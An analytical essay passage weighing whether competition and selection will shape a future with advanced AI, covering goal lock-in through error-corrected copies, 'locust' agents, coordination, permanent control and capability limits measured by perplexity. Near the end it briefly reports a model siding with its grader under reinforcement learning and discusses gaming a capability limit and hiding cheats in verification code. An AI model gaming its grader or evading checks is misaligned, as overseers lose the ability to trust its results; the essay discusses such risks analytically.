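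*Intelligence or Evolution?* argues that how much evolution explains depends mainly on the number of agents. If one agent were much more capable than all the others, its goals would explain what happened. Among many agents with similar abilities, evolution may explain more, and the world currently looks closer to this second case. Boudry and Friederich's forecast is therefore most convincing for an AI without rivals.

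According to an argument known as substrate-needs convergence, even this AI would not escape selection. Its hardware would wear out, so it would have to keep making new parts and running new code on them. The parts and code would vary, and variants that helped themselves persist would become more common. To prevent this, a controller inside the system would have to predict what every variant would do in the outside world, but it could model only a small part of that. Supporters conclude that the system would drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill people, perhaps within a few hundred years.

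The argument is right that variation never disappears completely, but its conclusion follows only if selection is stronger than correction. A variant that spreads 1% faster in each cycle of replacement will still decline if the controller removes just over 1% of its copies per cycle. The controller doesn't need to know why the variant spreads, but it does need to recognise it, as Ofria eventually did by following every line of descent. An AI that built all its own hardware might be able to do the same. The argument shows that a self-sustaining AI would need to keep correcting itself, but gives no good estimate of how often those corrections would fail.

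### Copying goals exactly

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this sort of correction could work extremely well. They think AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Assadi explains that values now change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI needn't age, could keep copies of itself, and could restore an earlier version if its goals had drifted.

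Living cells already correct most of their copying errors. According to Boudry and Friederich, the machinery that copies DNA miscopies about one unit in 100,000 before proofreading and repair reduce the error rate to one in ten billion. Computers can reduce errors much further by storing several copies and using whichever value most of them share.

Suppose an AI's goals take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in ten billion chance of coming out wrong whenever the AI renews its files. A single copy would pick up about 800 errors each time. If the AI keeps three copies, an error survives only when at least two of them are wrong at the same place, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² per bit. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance falls to about 10 × (10⁻¹⁰)³ per bit.

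| Files kept | Errors that survive each renewal | Average wait for one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | Less than one renewal |
| 3 | 0.00000024 | About 4 million renewals |
| 5 | 0.00000000000000008 | About 12 quadrillion renewals |

If the AI renewed five files once a year, the average wait for an error would be almost a million times the age of the universe. Random copying errors therefore would not prevent it from preserving a goal.

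This arithmetic holds only if the files go wrong independently. A software fault or a saboteur could change all five in the same way, and the vote would then confirm the change. Even an intact text can be interpreted in different ways. The wording of the First Amendment to the US Constitution has not changed since 1791, but judges still disagree about how it applies to websites. Storing a copy of the original AI along with its goals would help, since its successors could ask it what it had meant.

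Exact copying also doesn't protect an AI from competitors. An AI could keep its goals unchanged for a million years and still lose everything to a rival with different goals. Lock-in requires either an AI without serious rivals or goals that don't slow it down.

### Patient agents

Shulman's 2012 blog post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* argued that good goals might slow an agent down very little. Civilisations that settle space could put off spending on what they value until they have finished expanding. Until then, one that wanted happy people and one that wanted paperclips would do the same things. Their values would not affect their growth, so b would be zero without enforcement.

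Selection would instead favour patience, whatever a group ultimately wants. Suppose three groups start with equal resources. Two invest everything and grow by 5% per period, one planning to make art eventually and the other paperclips. The third group loves art just as much as the first but makes some along the way, so it grows by only 4.5%. After 100 periods it is 62% as large as either of the others, and after 1,000 periods it is less than 1% as large. The patient art lovers and the paperclip makers remain equal in size throughout.

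This is a good answer to Bostrom's fear that whatever doesn't help an agent compete must disappear. Because an AI that cares about beauty can wait to pursue it, this also weakens Hendrycks's claim that AIs that cared only about spreading would beat those that also cared about beauty.

But the patient group gets to make its art only if the competition ends while it still has resources to spend. If it would lose to its rivals as soon as it stopped investing, it could never safely start making art. It would also have to keep its love of art through all the periods when it didn't act on it, and exact copying of goals would help with that. People are in a worse position than the groups in the example because they need food throughout the competition to settle the galaxy.

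### Values with a built-in advantage

Carlsmith examines a more general form of Shulman's idea, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption." It holds, roughly, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals, so they have no inherent disadvantage.

Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from a different problem, and he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't separate the two clearly enough. A reliable agreement would benefit every side in an arms race, and better technology might make one possible. But an agreement wouldn't help against a rival that likes the race itself.

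His main example is an agent he compares to a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep the material for paperclips, but a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Other agents can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources they want to keep, and they have nothing to offer the locust in exchange for stopping.

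Even a small advantage in speed could matter over such distances. If everyone else travels at half the speed of light and has a head start of 1,000 years, locusts that go 1% faster will overtake them after about 50,000 light-years, half the width of the Milky Way, and reach everything beyond that first. The advantage disappears if everyone can travel at nearly the speed of light, since nobody can then go much faster. It also matters less if settled galaxies are easy to defend. One reply to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage over attack at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

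Carlsmith concedes that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he chose its values to defeat the assumption. Perhaps nobody will ever build one. Other disadvantages are more ordinary. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, and may spend time considering whether a plan is right while a less careful rival goes ahead. Agents that come to value power for its own sake may also have an advantage, so competition could gradually produce something like a locust.

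Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. But he thinks we shouldn't simply allow unlimited competition, because it would plausibly be very bad.

Shulman's argument and Carlsmith's are compatible. Selection needn't favour bad values, since many values spread equally well, but it will favour any that bring even a slight advantage. If such values exist, excluding them from the competition is much easier before their holders become powerful.

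### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to make a world government unnecessary. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals, as the Andaman Islanders could when no farming people had ships that could reach them.

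If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying them gives at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, that person would have to be roughly 80% sure at every step that the condition would be met. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, not to defend particular numbers. He succeeds if the three conditions are the only ways to avoid such a future. The estimate is also conditional on humanity not first becoming extinct or losing control to AI.

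Coordination has the best record of the three. In the 1970s, local fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. Governments have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But governments can't see each other's AI research nearly as easily as the fishers could see each other's boats.

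Technology might help with this. Assadi discusses cryptographic methods that let one side prove a fact without revealing anything else, and "treaty bots" that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. But he also describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write software for checking that a country was really dismantling nuclear warheads. The software had to look honest to expert readers while letting the country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. If experts can miss a trick in a short program they are free to read, they could easily miss one in a large AI model.

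### The price of stopping competition

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that competition explains most of history and will probably explain the future too. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he warns that a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably forbid travel to other stars, because it couldn't control colonies so far away. He argues that this government would also decay, because complex structures become harder to change as they age. With no rival to replace it when it failed, it could eventually cause civilisation to fail too.

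Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think that an institution run by AI would not decay like earlier ones, since it could restore an older version of itself. But an institution that always returns to its original goals would also keep the mistakes in them. If the governments of 1750 had been able to prevent their values from changing, many would have made slavery permanent. People later rejected slavery partly because they could argue about it, and partly because no single power could silence everyone who disagreed.

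In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson also argues that people who want to stop AI from changing the world overlook that our descendants' values would differ from ours even without it. Culture has changed at about the same rate as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years do now. He fears that progress would eventually halt if people voted to stop each change that frightened them.

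*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs the disagreement behind this. People worried about AI expect it to be more likely than future humans to kill everyone, and they expect its values to leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he expects change to be mostly gradual and lawful. He argues that companies and governments test their AIs closely and are liable for the damage those AIs cause.

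This fairly describes companies' incentives, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits it. But liability depends on courts still being able to make companies pay, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will weaken such institutions. Cultural change also differs from extinction, because parents usually live on when their children reject their values.

Carlsmith accepts much of Hanson's case against control. He compares controllers to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Control could lead to tyranny, or merely to a dull and incompetent monopoly that stops anyone from trying something new. But he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least against agents like the locusts.

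A rough calculation shows why people who expect different outcomes from competition disagree about permanent control. Suppose a future left to competition would be worth a fraction c of the best possible one, and an attempt at permanent control would achieve the best future with probability p and otherwise produce one with no value. The attempt is worth making only if p is greater than c. Someone who agrees with Hanson that competition will turn out fairly well might put c at 0.7, and would need to be more than 70% confident that control would achieve the best future. Someone who expects Bostrom's world without consciousness might put c near zero, and would accept a small chance of success. A permanent tyranny could also be worse than a future with no value, in which case p would have to be higher.

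Ending competition also doesn't guarantee that anyone is better off, since a government without rivals might not care about suffering. Tomasik (2013) points out in *The Future of Darwinism* that although Darwinian competition ultimately caused all the world's suffering, ending it on a large scale would probably not end the suffering.

People can avoid much of this drawback by choosing reversible measures. A fine on AI agents that break the law changes b, and a government can lower the fine if it is too high. A rule that people must approve each new copy of an agent can expire after five years unless legislators renew it. Such measures need maintenance and don't stop selection for good, but they let people correct mistakes, whereas a permanent singleton would have to be right from the start.

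### A limit on capability

A reversible measure of this kind could also apply to AI capabilities. Companies could agree on a limit that none of their models may exceed until its developer has shown adequate safeguards, and revise the limit as they learn more.

A shared limit, unlike Anthropic's former promise to pause alone, would let companies stop without falling behind one another. Each would then have less reason to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

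To enforce a limit, the companies would need a measure of capability. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1/(geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 in one place and 1/16 in another, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum score.

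But perplexity would be an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at its tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could also stay within the limit by making a model worse at predicting text unrelated to its tasks.

The larger problem is that if one trait is limited, selection can still act on the others. If companies could no longer compete by improving how well their models predict text, they would compete on traits that perplexity, the measure of that skill, doesn't capture. Similarly, a breeder who selects hens only for the number of eggs they lay gets hens that kill one another. Companies might, for example, rely more on reinforcement learning, which made o3 side more with its grader in the one training run that Højmark and colleagues studied. A limit on perplexity might therefore make models less capable in one respect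 but harder to trust. Using several measures would help, particularly if some tested what a model can do after all its training.

The agreement would also need penalties. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit money and lose it if they break the terms. AI companies could do the same. If passing a limit early would earn a company $10 billion and inspectors had an even chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion. Better inspection would reduce that sum. Inspection would be easier if the forbidden step, like enriching uranium, needed large and visible equipment.

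A deposit has no effect on a company that refuses to sign, and such a company could gain more the longer the others hold back. The companies that signed would then be under pressure to raise the limit before their safeguards were ready, so someone other than the companies would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.
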